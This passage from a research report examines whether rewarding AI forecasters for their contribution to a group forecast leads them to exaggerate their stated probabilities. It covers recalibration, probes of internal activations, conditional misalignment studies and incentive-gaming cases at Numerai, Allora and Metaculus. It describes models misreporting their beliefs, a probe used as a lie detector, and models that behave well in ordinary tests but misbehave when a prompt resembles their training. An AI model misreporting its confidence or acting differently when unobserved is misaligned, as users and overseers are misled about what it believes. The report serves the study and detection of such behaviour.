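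Finally, the researchers could let the models search for their own documents. They would then give the documents each version collected to the same untrained model and ask it for a forecast from each set. If forecasts based on the documents found under the contribution reward improved the group forecast more, the reward would have improved the search. Exaggeration in the trained models' reports wouldn't affect this test.

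Each part of the experiment would need several training runs. When Thinking Machines trained Qwen3.8-27B with a Brier reward, the model's average reward on new questions fell from 0.826 to 0.807 between steps 64 and 96, then recovered to 0.829 by step 128. With only one run for each part, researchers could easily mistake such a swing for an effect of the reward.

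## Can a user recover what the model believes?

A report that helps a group forecast can mislead someone who reads it alone. In the earlier example, reporting 1.0 for a belief of 0.6 worsened the expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.40. A user who knows the model exaggerates may be able to correct for it, but only if different beliefs still lead to different reports.

### What recalibration can repair

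The Brier score is the sum of two parts, as Foster and Hart explain in *Calibeating* (2022). Both are calculated by grouping a model's past forecasts by the number it reported. The *calibration score* is the average squared gap between that number and how often the events in the group happened. The *refinement score* measures how mixed the outcomes within each group were. If it rained on 40% of the days when the forecast was 70%, a user can read every 70% as 40%. Relabelling forecasts this way can bring the calibration score to zero, but it leaves the refinement score unchanged because the same days stay grouped together.

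A user can correct forecasts as they arrive, without waiting for all the results. The correction replaces each forecast with the frequency of the event on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same number. Foster and Hart prove that, for any sequence of forecasts and outcomes, this lowers the Brier score by the entire calibration score in the long run.

Even an extreme distortion can be fully reversible. In the earlier example of five forecasters with signals that are right 70% of the time, the leave-one-out reward led each forecaster to report 1 when it believed 0.7 and 0 when it believed 0.3. A user with a record of past results would learn to read 1 as 0.7 and 0 as 0.3, which would improve the expected score of a single report from 0.30 to 0.21, the same as for an honest report.

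When a model reports many different numbers, users usually fit a smooth curve instead. *Platt scaling* multiplies the log-odds of each forecast by one number and adds another, both fitted to past outcomes. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) fitted such curves on one half of its data and applied them to the other. The curves reduced calibration error but hardly changed how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't.

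A user who lacks the model's track record in one field might borrow a correction from another. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) finds that this can work well if the model errs in the same direction in both fields. But a leave-one-out reward pushes the model's reports away from its prediction of the other forecasters' reports, so the exaggeration has no fixed direction.

### What the averaging reward hides

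Under a leave-one-out reward and a plain average, a model's best report depends on both its belief, p, and the average it expects from the others, m. In a group of five, a report of 0.8 could come from a belief of 0.40, 0.56 or 0.72, depending on whether m is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. If the three cases are equally common and the beliefs are well calibrated, the user's best estimate is 0.56. Its expected Brier score is 0.017 worse than if the user knew the belief. A user who knew m could work out the belief exactly, but someone who sees only one model's forecast doesn't know m.

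Reports can't go below 0 or above 1, so a user can't always recover the model's belief, even if they know m. With five forecasters and m = 0.5, every belief of 0.6 or more becomes a report of 1.0. If half of these reports come from a belief of 0.6 and half from a belief of 0.9, the events happen 75% of the time.

| What the user relies on | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| The report of 1.0 at face value | 0.250 |
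| The recalibrated forecast of 0.75 | 0.188 |
| The model's belief of 0.6 or 0.9 | 0.165 |

Recalibration recovers most of the loss in this example, but the remaining loss could matter a great deal for a decision. Someone who should act only if the probability is above 0.8 would never act on a forecast of 0.75, and would miss every case in which the model believed the probability was 0.9.

The recalibrated forecasts would also pass a calibration test, since events given a probability of 0.75 happen 75% of the time. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies an expert who wants to influence a decision-maker but has to pass such a test. The expert's forecasts must be right on average, but they can still be less informative than truthful ones.

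### Moving the correction into the aggregation rule

An operator can avoid this loss by asking for beliefs and making the adjustment itself. The idea comes from the *revelation principle*, which economists developed in the 1970s. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* page on the 2007 economics award explains that someone looking for the best mechanism only needs to consider mechanisms that ask people directly for their private information and make honesty a best choice.

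Suppose forecasters have reached an equilibrium in which each converts its belief into a distorted report. The operator could instead ask each forecaster for its belief and apply the same conversion before averaging. Stating a false belief would then have the same effect as submitting a different report in the original system, which would not earn the forecaster more in equilibrium. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium of the new system. The group forecast is the same as before, and the operator also has honest beliefs to show to users. Multiplying honest estimates by 5/3, as in the earlier Gaussian example, is one such conversion.

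The new system gives forecasters no incentive to supply the information that the old one lost. If the operator converts both 0.6 and 0.9 to 1.0, a forecaster that believes 0.9 earns the same for reporting either number, so honesty is a best choice but not the only one.

The conversion also depends on m, so the operator must either ask each forecaster for m or calculate it. Calculating it requires the starting probability, the quality of each forecaster's evidence and how much of that evidence they share. The operator must also know which equilibrium the forecasters would have reached, since a mechanism can have several. But an operator who knew how all the evidence is related could combine honest beliefs correctly without imitating anyone's distortions.

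In practice, operators can estimate a correction from past results. One common method, *extremizing*, pushes a combined forecast away from 0.5. A standard version averages the forecasters' log-odds and multiplies the result by a number *a*. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) shows that this is a form of Platt scaling. For the earlier pair of forecasters who both believe 0.7, the right value of *a* is 1 if they read the same article and 2 if their evidence is independent. Any single value of *a* is a compromise between such cases. An operator who fits *a* to exaggerated reports will also have to refit it once the models are honest, because the old value corrects for exaggeration that is no longer there.

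### Asking without the reward

A user who can't change the system could try asking the model again in a setting that doesn't mention the reward. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, tested a similar idea on pressure from users. Their models answered yes-or-no questions using evidence of stated reliability, so the researchers could calculate the correct probability. When a user applied pressure without offering evidence, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer 77% of the time. The researchers then ran the model on the same prompt without the pressure and copied its internal representation of the answer into the original run. With this change, the model resisted pressure in all 300 test cases and still responded to real evidence.

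This method requires a prompt in which the pressure can be separated from the evidence. Training on a contribution reward would change the model's weights, so there might be no sentence to remove. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) suggests that this difference matters. In its experiment, models almost always picked the report with the highest payoff when the prompt listed the payoffs, but they were much less consistent when they had to work out the best report from a description of the rules. A model that had learned to exaggerate through training wouldn't need either kind of prompt to do it.

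Changing the context can also change a model's answer for unrelated reasons. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models' confidence in an answer was up to 19.6% higher when the prompt presented the answer as their own instead of the user's. So if a model gives different numbers in two contexts, the difference doesn't show which number, if either, is the model's belief.

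### Comparing reports with decisions

A model's decisions can contain information that its stated probability leaves out. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, 2026) asked four models for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, each model had to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. If the stated probability reflected all the model's information, also knowing its decision wouldn't help predict whether the patient had the condition.

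Adding the decision improved predictions in all 16 combinations of model and medical task, and recalibrating the probabilities didn't change this. The average reduction in squared prediction error was 15% for Llama-4 Scout but only 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. Telling GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 that they would be scored by squared error changed their stated probabilities about as much as asking again.

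The same test could detect the information lost when a model reports different beliefs as the same extreme probability. If a model reports 1.0 for beliefs of both 0.6 and 0.9 but accepts riskier bets when it believes 0.9, its bets will predict outcomes better than its reports do. But a model that distorted its decisions in the same way would pass the test. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out that a sophisticated model is deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

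### Checking related questions

Probabilities for related events have to fit together. The chances that an event will and won't happen must add up to 1, for example. But a model that exaggerates under the leave-one-out reward can pass this check easily. If it reports r for an event, the formula for its best report gives

n(1 − p) − (n − 1)(1 − m) = 1 − r

for the opposite event, so the two reports always add up to 1.

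A user can learn more from reports on nested events. Suppose a model in a group of five believes that a candidate has a 60% chance of winning by at least 1 point and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5. It expects each of the others to report 60% and 40%, respectively. Its best reports are then 60% for winning by at least 1 point and 90% for winning by at least 5. These are inconsistent, because a candidate who wins by at least 5 points also wins by at least 1.

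Models also break these rules when they aren't rewarded for contribution. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 search results and asked it to forecast 1,587 questions, along with related questions written by another model. They then trained a smaller model to read the forecasts and reasoning for each set of related questions and make the forecasts consistent. The table compares this method with other ways of adjusting the forecasts.

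| Adjustment | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Change in violations of nesting |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model reconciles the forecasts | −9.3% | −82.5% |
| Average of ten separate runs | −6.6% | −53.5% |
| Move to the nearest consistent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| Platt scaling | +1.7% | +5.3% |
| Untrained model reconciles the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |

The untrained model removed every violation but made the forecasts less accurate, so consistent probabilities aren't necessarily a good guide to what the forecaster knows. When the trained model couldn't read the reasoning, its improvement in Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. The written reasoning evidently contained useful information missing from the reported numbers.

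### Reading internal activations

Researchers can also look for a belief inside the model using a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes on an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model to predict whether its answers would be right. When the model stated a confidence of 0.93, it was right only 70% of the time. The calibration error was 0.093 for its stated confidence and 0.044 for the probe.

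This result doesn't show that the model knew more than it reported. The probe learned from real outcomes to correct overconfidence, as ordinary recalibration does. It was no better than the model's stated confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, the probe ranked the right answer higher 75.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% for stated confidence.

The evidence is stronger for GLM-4.5-Air, a general-purpose model, where these figures were 78.3% for the probe and 69.1% for stated confidence. Recalibrating the reports with a rising curve can't change their ranking, so this probe was using information missing from the reports. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) also finds that probes add most where models are often confidently wrong. On a test of common misconceptions, where 39% of the confident answers were wrong, probes clearly outperformed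 the models' own confidence.

Sarfati and colleagues also describe their probes as lie detectors. They removed news articles from the prompt one at a time, which moved the forecast by more than 5 percentage points in 460 cases. In 107 of these, the written reasoning showed no corresponding change, but the probe's reading usually moved in the same direction as the forecast, so the probe detected an influence that the reasoning left out. However, a probe could reveal an exaggerated forecast only if its reading differed from the stated probability, and this experiment didn't test that.

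A model may not have a single internal number that corresponds to its belief. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that a probe on Qwen2.5-7B followed the answer the model kept during a conversation. If exaggeration changes what a probe measures, the probe's reading will be distorted too. Probes can also fail on unfamiliar subjects. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no stable benefit from moving its confidence measures between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

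Researchers could test a probe on the invented events proposed earlier, where they know what each model should believe. They would train the probe on honest models to estimate the correct probability, then apply it to models trained on a contribution reward. If a model reported 1.0 and the probe still gave 0.7, that would be good evidence that the model still believed 0.7. They would need to check that the probe's output didn't just reflect other effects of training. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) warns of this problem in its own probes, which distinguished models trained on wrong answers from honest ones.

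### Proper scores can also lose information

Training a model to state its confidence under a proper score should remove the need to recover its beliefs, but the stated confidences can be coarse. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that standard training with calibration rewards improved the Brier score and calibration but made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The models tried few different confidence values during training, so the algorithm had few to select from. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports a similar collapse to a few values and instead reads confidence directly from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs.

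A model can also become much better calibrated mostly by learning how often events happen. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained a model to estimate its chance of success while carrying out household tasks in a text-based simulation. Its average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, much closer to the actual success rate of 0.057. Its ability to tell promising steps from unpromising ones improved less.

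### Does misreporting spread?

How a model learns to report confidence can carry over to tasks it didn't train on. Damani and colleagues trained models on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, then tested them on six other sets of questions, including mathematics and science. The average calibration error on those sets was 0.40 for the original model, 0.46 for the model rewarded only for correct answers, and 0.21 for the model also trained with a Brier reward. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, found that training their model, OpenForecaster, to forecast news events also improved its calibration on other kinds of questions.

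These benefits can disappear in a new domain, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) found for one training method. None of these studies tested a contribution reward, but they make it plausible that a model trained to exaggerate in a group would also be overconfident when a user asked it directly for a forecast.

Whether such training would lead to broader dishonesty is more speculative. The closest evidence is an analogy with *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour elsewhere. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on incorrect answers in narrow fields became more deceptive in other situations. But the effect isn't universal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 models after training them on bad code and, separately, on bad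 medical advice, and found that six became less truthful after both, two after only one and four after neither. A contribution reward is also a much milder influence than examples of harmful answers, since it reinforces numbers that make a forecast more accurate.

Ordinary tests could miss misreporting that appears only in certain settings. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard test questions, but to 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers in a code-like format. By analogy, a forecaster could be honest in normal conversation but exaggerate whenever a prompt resembled those from its training.

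### A signal or an assertion?

Some people would say there is nothing to recover, because a number intended only for an average was never a statement of belief. Few would call it a lie when someone selling a piano asks for more than it is worth to them. Similarly, a report of 1.0 could mean "move the average up as far as possible". The MASK benchmark's definition of lying requires the speaker to intend that the listener accept the statement, and an averaging formula doesn't accept or reject anything.

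This view is reasonable for a closed system in which only the group forecast reaches users. It is less convincing when an operator displays each model's number as its "probability", because readers will then take it as an assertion. Explaining the convention wouldn't be enough, since nobody can tell from a report of 1.0 whether the model's belief was 0.6 or 0.9.

The wording of the training prompts might also matter. If a prompt asks for a probability but the reward favours a number other than the model's own estimate, the model may learn to distort its answers whenever someone asks for a probability. Asking for "a number to enter into the average" could help the model separate that task from reporting its own estimate. Dubiński and colleagues tested a comparable approach, using training prompts that presented bad behaviour as acceptable. It prevented misaligned answers to ordinary questions,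 but even harmless prompts could still produce them if they resembled the training prompts.

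## What has happened where forecasters are paid for contribution?

Since 2020, the hedge fund Numerai has offered to pay outside data scientists for their contribution. Participants rank stocks by expected performance, and the fund trades on a weighted average of these rankings, called the Meta Model. As Numerai's *Staking* explains, participants can put up a stake in NMR, the company's digital token. Numerai pays them more NMR for good scores and destroys part of their stake for bad ones. Rankings with larger stakes get more weight in the Meta Model, and those without a stake get none.

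### How Numerai measures contribution

Numerai pays participants for CORR, the correlation between their stock rankings and how the stocks later perform, and for Meta Model Contribution (MMC). According to Numerai's *MMC(2)*, the original MMC was a leave-one-out measure, which the company replaced before it began paying for contribution.

Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)* gives the current calculation. Write p for the submission and m for the Meta Model, each a list with one number per stock, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Numerai first removes the part of the submission that the Meta Model already explains:

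p′ = p − (correlation of p and m) × m.

MMC is the covariance of p′ with the stocks' results, so a copy of the Meta Model scores zero. Numerai also describes MMC as a measure of how much the Meta Model's correlation with the results would change if the submission's stake rose slightly. This makes it similar to Wang and colleagues' feedback reward, which encouraged people to state opinions at the ends of the scale. Numerai prevents that kind of exaggeration by using only how each submission ranks the stocks, so doubling every prediction doesn't change the score.

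Participants can still gain by ranking stocks in a different order from the one they believe. Suppose a participant's honest predictions have a correlation of 0.8 with the Meta Model. Their expected MMC is highest if they remove the part of their predictions that is correlated with the Meta Model and submit only the remainder. Ignoring the conversion to ranks, honest predictions would score √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 times as much. The best submission can rank a stock near the bottom even though the participant expects it to do well, if the Meta Model rates it even higher. Participants would need to know the Meta Model in advance to calculate this submission exactly, but they can learn from past versions.

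Paying for CORR as well moves the best submission back towards the participant's belief. Until recently the formula was 3 × CORR + 15 × MMC. The two parts had nearly equal weight despite the different multipliers, because MMC is on the smaller scale of the results. Numerai's *Definitions* shows that these come in five steps from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.22. In the example, the best submission under this formula would have had a correlation of about 0.93 with the participant's belief and 0.53 with the Meta Model.

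It would be unfair to call this deception, because Numerai tells participants that moving further from the Meta Model makes large scores possible. Participants have responded. In *Numerai* (2025), kenfus, who finished that season fourth for MMC, wrote that a positive score takes a "differentiated signal, not just decent raw accuracy". *Numerai Weekly Champion v4* (Noptus, 2026), a published set of models, includes one trained on residuals. The published material doesn't show whether such models found new information or subtracted what others already knew.

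### Why the pay rule kept changing

| Start | What a stake could earn on |
|---|---|
| 31 May 2020 | MMC becomes available as an option |
| Later | CORR, True Contribution or both, at the participant's choice |
| 2 January 2024 | 0.5 × CORR + 2 × MMC |
| Before round 1343 | 0.75 × CORR + 2.25 × MMC |
| Round 1343 | 3 × CORR + 15 × MMC, over 60 days |
| Round 1393 (6 November 2026) | 8 × NCORR + 32 × NMMC, over 60 days |

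True Contribution (TC) measured how much a submission improved the returns of a simulated portfolio. Numerai feeds the Meta Model into an optimizer that limits risks, so an accurate submission may have little effect on what the fund buys. Numerai's *True Contribution Details* describes a first version that left out each participant in turn. That version gave identical submissions different scores if their stakes differed, and always gave submissions without a stake a score of zero. The final version calculated how much returns would change if a stake rose slightly. It repeated this calculation 100 times, each time dropping a random half of the stakes, and averaged the results.

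Numerai abandoned TC because participants couldn't calculate it themselves and because it depended on optimizer settings that differed between the company's funds and changed over time. The company also said that its performance had been most stable while it was paying for MMC, although many other things changed between those periods.

Another problem was that participants could choose their own measure. Numerai's *Changing Scoring & Payouts Again To MMC Only* reported that many large stakers had persistently negative TC but had staked only on CORR. Stakes earned an average of 30.65% over a year in which the fund did poorly. The fund's results under TC are therefore weak evidence about contribution pay, since participants who harmed the portfolio could opt out of being paid for contribution.

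Numerai first planned to pay only for MMC. Participants warned that everyone would keep retraining to predict whatever the Meta Model had missed, and one predicted that the model would swing between a few directions. The forecasters in the earlier Gaussian example did swing when they all updated at once. The rule Numerai adopted in January 2024 kept some pay for CORR, which gives participants a fixed target.

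One participant also alleged gaming under TC, claiming in *TC isn't really True Contribution* that many people had earned high scores by ignoring CORR, or even forcing it negative to stand out. Another replied that noise can't produce high scores for long because it is as likely to lose TC as to gain it. In *Another way to optimize for TC*, a participant observed that submissions less correlated with the Meta Model had higher and more volatile TC. This pattern could come from people distorting their submissions to be less correlated, as theory predicts, or from unusual models that contained useful information.

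The November 2026 rule again combines accuracy and contribution. Numerai's *Scoring* defines NCORR and NMMC as versions of the two scores that first remove the part of a prediction explained by a set of known exposures. Numerai also scheduled a penalty for "churn", the amount by which these adjusted predictions change between submissions, to start on 14 November. A participant with average churn c keeps this fraction of any positive payout:

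min(1, 2 / (1 + e^(10(c − 0.1)))).

Churn of up to 0.1 is not penalized, but at 0.2 a participant keeps only 54% of what they would otherwise earn. Someone whose beliefs change quickly may now earn more by submitting a smoothed version of them. The penalty also discourages participants from repeatedly changing their submissions to target the Meta Model's latest mistakes.

### A documented exploit

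The clearest case of gaming at Numerai involved a bonus for ranking high on the leaderboard. Numerai's *Leaderboard Bonus Exploit Uncovered* describes three accounts that each staked 40 NMR on the same day in October 2019. Their scores added up to zero in every round, so ordinary gains and losses cancelled out across the accounts, but whichever one did best could collect the bonus. The combined stake grew from 120 to 222 NMR in less than six months.

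The owner can't have believed all three of these submissions, which is rare direct evidence about honesty. Numerai first announced that it would ban the accounts and reverse the payments. It then let the owner keep the earnings, partly because the owner had never rebalanced the stakes and so seemed to believe in the leading model. The company accepted that it was responsible for designing a rule nobody could exploit. *MMC Payouts and Other Tweaks* set 9 September 2020 as the end of the bonus.

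The trick worked because the bonus rewarded success without an equal penalty for failure. The November 2026 rule introduces a similar imbalance, because a stake can gain up to 200% but lose at most 100%. Suppose someone puts equal stakes on two opposite submissions, and the payout formula gives 1.5 for one and −1.5 for the other. The first gains 150% and the second loses 100%, for a net profit of half of one stake. Under the previous limits of 100% in both directions, the two would have cancelled out. This example follows from the formula and is not a documented case, and it works only if the scores are large enough to exceed the loss limit.

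Numerai argues that people who risk their own money are genuinely trying to be accurate. A stake does discourage careless entries, but it doesn't change which submission pays best, because it multiplies the payout for every possible submission by the same amount.

### Allora's leave-one-out reward

Allora is a network that combines predictions from independently run AI models, called workers, on subjects such as asset prices. The combined prediction is a weighted average, and a worker's past performance affects its weight. Other participants, called reputers, report how large the errors were once the true value is known.

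Allora uses a version of the leave-one-out reward for its workers. It recalculates the network's prediction without a given worker, then takes the difference between the logarithms of the two losses. Some workers forecast how well other workers will do, and Allora also scores these forecasters by what they add when included. Allora's documentation still lists these measures as the basis for worker rewards.

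Allora presents honesty as an aim, writing in its announcement of an early technical paper that a reward should be "a means of rewarding the truth" rather than a return on a worker's stake. Its rules depend on workers sending useful predictions, but a leave-one-out reward doesn't guarantee that they are the workers' own best estimates. The research on similar networks tests accuracy. *Optimizing Decentralized Online Learning* (2025) uses simulations to find the settings for weights and rewards that minimize the network's loss. *Context-Aware Inference via Performance Forecasting* (2025) finds that adding a worker that predicts the others' performance can make the network more accurate.

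The earlier results suggest that a worker could gain by exaggerating. But unlike a plain average, the weighting here restrains exaggeration, because a worker that keeps exaggerating will look inaccurate when judged individually and be given less weight in later rounds.

Taking the logarithm of the loss can create a separate problem. Consider a yes-or-no event with a probability of 0.6, and suppose the loss is the squared error. A network forecast of 0.6 has an expected log loss of

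0.6 × ln(0.16) + 0.4 × ln(0.36) = −1.51,

where lower is better. A forecast of 0.99 has one of −5.53. The logarithm gives so much credit for a tiny error that near-certainty pays, even though the squared error alone is strictly proper. For a price with a symmetric, single-peaked distribution, the best network prediction is still the centre. An operator who applied this formula to individual yes-or-no events would encourage extreme forecasts however it combined the reports.

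### Metaculus pays for relative accuracy

The forecasting platform Metaculus uses a *peer score*, which is a forecaster's logarithmic score minus the average logarithmic score of the others on the same question. This compares forecasters but doesn't reward them for moving the group forecast.

The peer score follows the safe design described at the start, so honesty is a dominant strategy for someone who wants the highest expected score. Prizes complicate this. The usual prize rule in Metaculus tournaments, including those for bots, adds up each participant's peer scores to get a total, T, and pays

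prize pool × max(T, 0)² / sum of max(T, 0)² over all participants.

Squaring bots' totals to set their prizes encourages risk-taking. Suppose a bot has a total of zero before the last question, and it and all the other bots believe the probability is 0.6. On Metaculus's scale, which multiplies the logarithms by 100, an honest report leaves its total at zero, so it wins nothing. If it reports 0.8 instead and the event happens, it gains 29 points and wins some prize money. If the event doesn't happen, it loses 69 points but still wins nothing, just as it would have with an honest report. Bots with high totals have less reason to gamble. For a bot with 500 points, the same gamble would lower the expected square of its total from 250,000 to about 242,000.

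Older criticisms of Metaculus concern its earlier scoring rules and top-heavy prizes. Sempere and Lawsen, in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, argue that its tournaments discouraged people from sharing information and encouraged them to distort their probabilities to finish in the top few places. *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, a post by Lawsen in collaboration with Sempere, adds that under the old points system, a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by copying the community median on every question. Metaculus has since overhauled its scores and leaderboards. These arguments show what the rules rewarded, and the near-tie between bots and professionals in 2026 shows that the bots were accurate. We can't infer from either how often a bot reported something other than its best estimate.

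### Contests with one winner

Accuracy contests that pay only the top places can remove the incentive to be honest. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, two forecasters compete on a single event. One believes its probability is 0.8, and the other believes it is 0.9. If both report honestly, the first scores better only if the event doesn't happen, so it believes it has a 20% chance of winning. By reporting anything above 0.9, it could raise that chance to 80%, because it would then win whenever the event happens.

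People do report strategically in practice. Andrew Landgraf won the 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. This is better evidence of strategic reporting than anything in the dispute over TC, because he described his own method. The contest paid for accuracy rather than contribution.

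Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without a random element can make honesty the only best choice. They propose a lottery in which a forecaster's chance of winning depends on its proper score minus the average of the others' scores. In the example, a forecaster that honestly reports 0.8 estimates its chance of winning at 50.5%, and reporting 0.95 instead would lower that to 49.4%. But the lottery often picks the less accurate forecaster, especially when there are few events.

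*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best forecaster in a contest may want to report less extreme probabilities than it believes, even when there are many questions. Many organizers assume that enough questions will keep forecasters roughly honest. Suppose one forecaster knows that each event has a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, and the rest know nothing and always report 0.5. If the expert reports honestly, it wins when the likelier outcome occurs in more than 70% of the events. If it reports 0.7 and 0.3 instead, it needs only 60%. Hedging worsens the expert's expected score but makes it more likely to win.

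The gain from hedging can be very small, though. With 32 events, the honest expert already wins 99.9% of the time, so a real forecaster might not bother to hedge. Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants will be approximately honest if both have a chance of winning and are uncertain enough about the outcomes and each other's reports.

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, propose to reduce the role of luck by scoring each forecaster against an aggregate of the other forecasters' reports instead of the outcome. If an event with a true probability of 0.05 happens, scoring against the outcome gives a good forecast of 0.06 a terrible score. WOMAC would compare that forecast with the aggregate, which might be 0.04. It uses the outcomes of the other questions to learn how best to combine the reports. On real forecasting data, WOMAC scores predicted performance on new questions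 better than ordinary scores did.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about what forecasters know, honesty can be an equilibrium in a contest that scores them against the true probability. They don't prove it for WOMAC, which has only an estimate of that probability. They also write that no meaningful competition they know of has used the earlier honest designs, partly because organizers don't want to pick winners at random.

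WOMAC could discourage the information that contribution rewards are meant to attract. A forecaster that wants to be close to the others' aggregate should report what it expects that aggregate to be. In the earlier example with 70% signals, a forecaster who believes 0.7 expects any one of the others to report 0.532 on average. If WOMAC used the report of a single other forecaster as the standard, the expected target would therefore be 0.532 rather than the honest 0.7. The problem shrinks as the other forecasters collectively know more, but it remains for someone who has found evidence that none of them has.

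## Which reward designs keep reports honest and still value diversity?

Metaculus's peer score favours honesty but not contribution to the group forecast, and Allora's leave-one-out reward does the opposite. An operator who wants both can look for a compromise, or use one rule to pay forecasters and another to choose and weight them.

### Pay for accuracy, choose by contribution

The simplest way to separate the aims of honesty and diversity is to reward each forecaster only for its own accuracy. Its contribution to the group forecast is then used only to decide whether it joins the group and how much weight it gets.

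Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested weights of this kind. They measured how each person performed relative to the group and built a weighted forecast from those with positive contributions. This forecast beat unweighted combinations in a test with 1,233 forecasters and almost 200 current events. According to slides from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a US government forecasting contest, contribution weights also beat weights based only on past individual accuracy, because they favour "people who have knowledge against the crowd". The project also calls the method robust to dishonest forecasters. This refers to how well the group forecast holds up when some reports are dishonest, not to whether the weights give anyone a reason to be dishonest.

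### When future weight is valuable

The separation fails if forecasters want weight for its own sake. The Good Judgment Project gave its top 2% the title of "Superforecaster" and perks such as paid conference travel. Similarly, the developer of an AI model may earn more when operators give the model more weight.

*Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) studies forecasters who care only about their weight in the group forecast. After each event, the operator multiplies a forecaster's weight by a number that depends on its report and the outcome. Honesty is a best choice exactly when that number is a proper score. If the operator instead reduces weights in proportion to the absolute error, forecasters do best to report 0 or 1. Suppose one forecaster believes 0.49, another is certain that the event will happen, and they have equal weight. The first reports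 0 and the second reports 1, so their reports average 0.5, although their beliefs average 0.745.

Misreporting can increase the operator's loss. Suppose the operator predicts whichever outcome has more weight behind it. If forecasters are honest, the operator's long-run loss is at most about twice that of the best forecaster. If they respond to the incentives of the absolute-error rule instead, it can be four times the best forecaster's loss. The spherical rule, a proper score, limits it to about 3.4 times.

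A proper score isn't always enough to keep reports honest, though, because a forecaster's influence depends on its share of the total weight. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) shows that dividing by the total can make misreporting worthwhile. Suppose three forecasters start with equal weights, and the operator multiplies each weight by one minus half the forecaster's Brier score. Two report 0, and the third believes the probability is 0.5. If the event happens, the other two lose half their weight, so any weight the third keeps is a larger share of the total. The third therefore has more reason to avoid a bad score in that case, and its best report is about 0.533. This raises its expected share only slightly, from 0.3855 to 0.3857.

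Freeman and colleagues' solution is to update the shares directly:

new share = old share × [1 − η(own loss − average loss)].

η controls how fast shares change, and the average weights each forecaster's loss by its share. The new shares add up to one without rescaling. A forecaster's new share falls linearly with its own loss, so under a proper score it does best by reporting honestly. In tests on forecasts for a season of 267 American football games, this rule did almost exactly as well as the standard one when both received the same reports.

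The guarantee covers only a forecaster's share at the next event, so a forecaster that plans further ahead can still gain by misreporting, although the gains in Freeman and colleagues' examples are negligible. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) removes this incentive with a lottery. For each past event, the operator picks one forecaster at random and gives it a penalty point with probability 1/2 plus a quarter of its loss. The operator then follows the forecaster with the fewest points, and redraws all the points before the next event. An honest report minimizes the expected loss, and therefore the chance of a point, however far ahead the forecaster looks. The proof assumes that a forecaster's knowledge of one event, and of the others' reports on it, doesn't help it predict later events.

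These algorithms set weights by individual accuracy and aim to do nearly as well as the best single forecaster. Their guarantees don't cover weights based on contribution to the group forecast. If an operator uses this month's leave-one-out scores to set next month's weights, a forecaster that values weight effectively receives a leave-one-out reward a month late, so it has the same reason to exaggerate.

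An operator can avoid this by measuring each model's contribution on reports it has already made under an accuracy reward, and by not using the resulting weights to set pay or train models. A model that is no longer being trained can't respond to its weight, but its developer still can, for instance by releasing whichever new version is likely to receive the most weight.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

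Operators with a fixed budget often prefer relative scores. *Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions* divides a fixed pot among N sellers of forecasts. Seller i, whose score s_i lies between 0 and 1, receives the share

(1/N) × [1 + s_i − average score of the other sellers].

If three sellers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, they receive 38.3%, 33.3% and 28.3% of the pot. The shares always add up to the whole pot, and no seller has to pay in. As in the safe design described at the start, the formula only subtracts the others' scores, so honesty is a dominant strategy if the score is strictly proper.

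But the formula ignores the group forecast, so it doesn't reward diversity. In the earlier example of two candidates to join a group of four, the first had an expected Brier score of 0.17 and the second 0.20, but the second would have improved the group forecast twenty times as much. With one minus the Brier score as s_i, the first candidate would still earn more per question, by 0.6% of the pot.

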